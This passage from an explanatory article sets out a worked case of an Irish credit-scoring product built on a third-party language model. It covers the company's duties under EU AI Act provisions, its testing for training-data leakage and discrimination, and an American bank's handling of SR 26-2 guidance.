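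The adopter can buy some of the missing services elsewhere. A hosting company may agree to keep a version available, watch for reported faults and accept some liability for its own mistakes. But it can't supply facts the developer never published about the training data.

### A credit-scoring product whose model developer refuses to say more

Suppose an Irish company builds a product that scores loan applicants. The product uses a language model, accessed through the model developer's online service, to read an applicant's bank statements and estimate the chance of default. The company wants to sell the product to banks in the EU and to an American bank with $200 billion in assets. The model's developer provides the Annex XII information but refuses to share test results or further details of its training data.

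The company should first check whether the developer is allowed to refuse. If an item from Annex XII is missing, the company can complain to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If the developer also won't agree in writing on the help the company needs, the company can invoke Article 25. But the developer may be entitled to keep some of its data secret, and a complaint could take longer than the company can wait.

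The refusal doesn't reduce the company's own duties. As the provider of a high-risk system, it must describe how it used the pretrained model and keep dated and signed reports of its tests. It can do much of the necessary testing without the developer's help.

The model may have learned the outcomes of old loans indirectly. If it was trained on 2025 news about a factory closing, it may then seem better than it is at predicting which of the factory's workers would default on loans made in 2024. The company can't inspect the training data to rule this out, but Annex XII entitles it to the model's release date. It can test the model on loans made after that date, whose outcomes couldn't have been in the training data. But it may have to wait a year or more for the results, and it needs the developer to keep the same version available until then.

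Old loans have another weakness, which no data from the developer would fix. A bank knows whether people repaid only if it lent them money. If it used to reject most self-employed applicants, its records contain little evidence of how well the model would assess them. To collect the missing data, a partner bank could lend €2,000 each to 500 randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally reject. If 15% of them repaid nothing, the test would cost €150,000 in lost loans, less the interest from the others.

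The company can test for some kinds of discrimination more cheaply. It could take 1,000 applications, change only the first name from a man's to a woman's, and count how often the score changes by more than it does between two runs of the same application. This won't reveal indirect discrimination, such as lower scores for part-time workers, most of whom may be women. To detect that, the company has to compare error rates between groups of real borrowers.

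From 2 December 2027, the company must complete its own conformity assessment before it puts a new product of this kind on the EU market. Its European customers will have to assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using it, and follow the instructions and oversee it while they use it.

The American bank has to decide whether SR 26-2 applies at all. If the model writes an assessment in words and other software extracts a score, the product is plainly generative and falls outside the guidance. If the company has retrained the model to produce only a probability, the bank could reasonably treat it as an ordinary credit model. The agencies don't define generative AI in the guidance, so the bank should record its decision and reasons.

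The work is much the same either way. The bank's validators, or outsiders it hires, should test the product on American applicants, because results from Irish and German borrowers are weak evidence about people with different credit histories and loans. The company can help by giving the bank its full test results, which its own supplier refused to do for it.

If the company can't gather enough evidence before its deadline, it can limit the product to the groups of borrowers it has tested, or switch to a model whose developer has published the training data. That model may score slightly lower on public benchmarks, but the company could search its training data for news about the factory.
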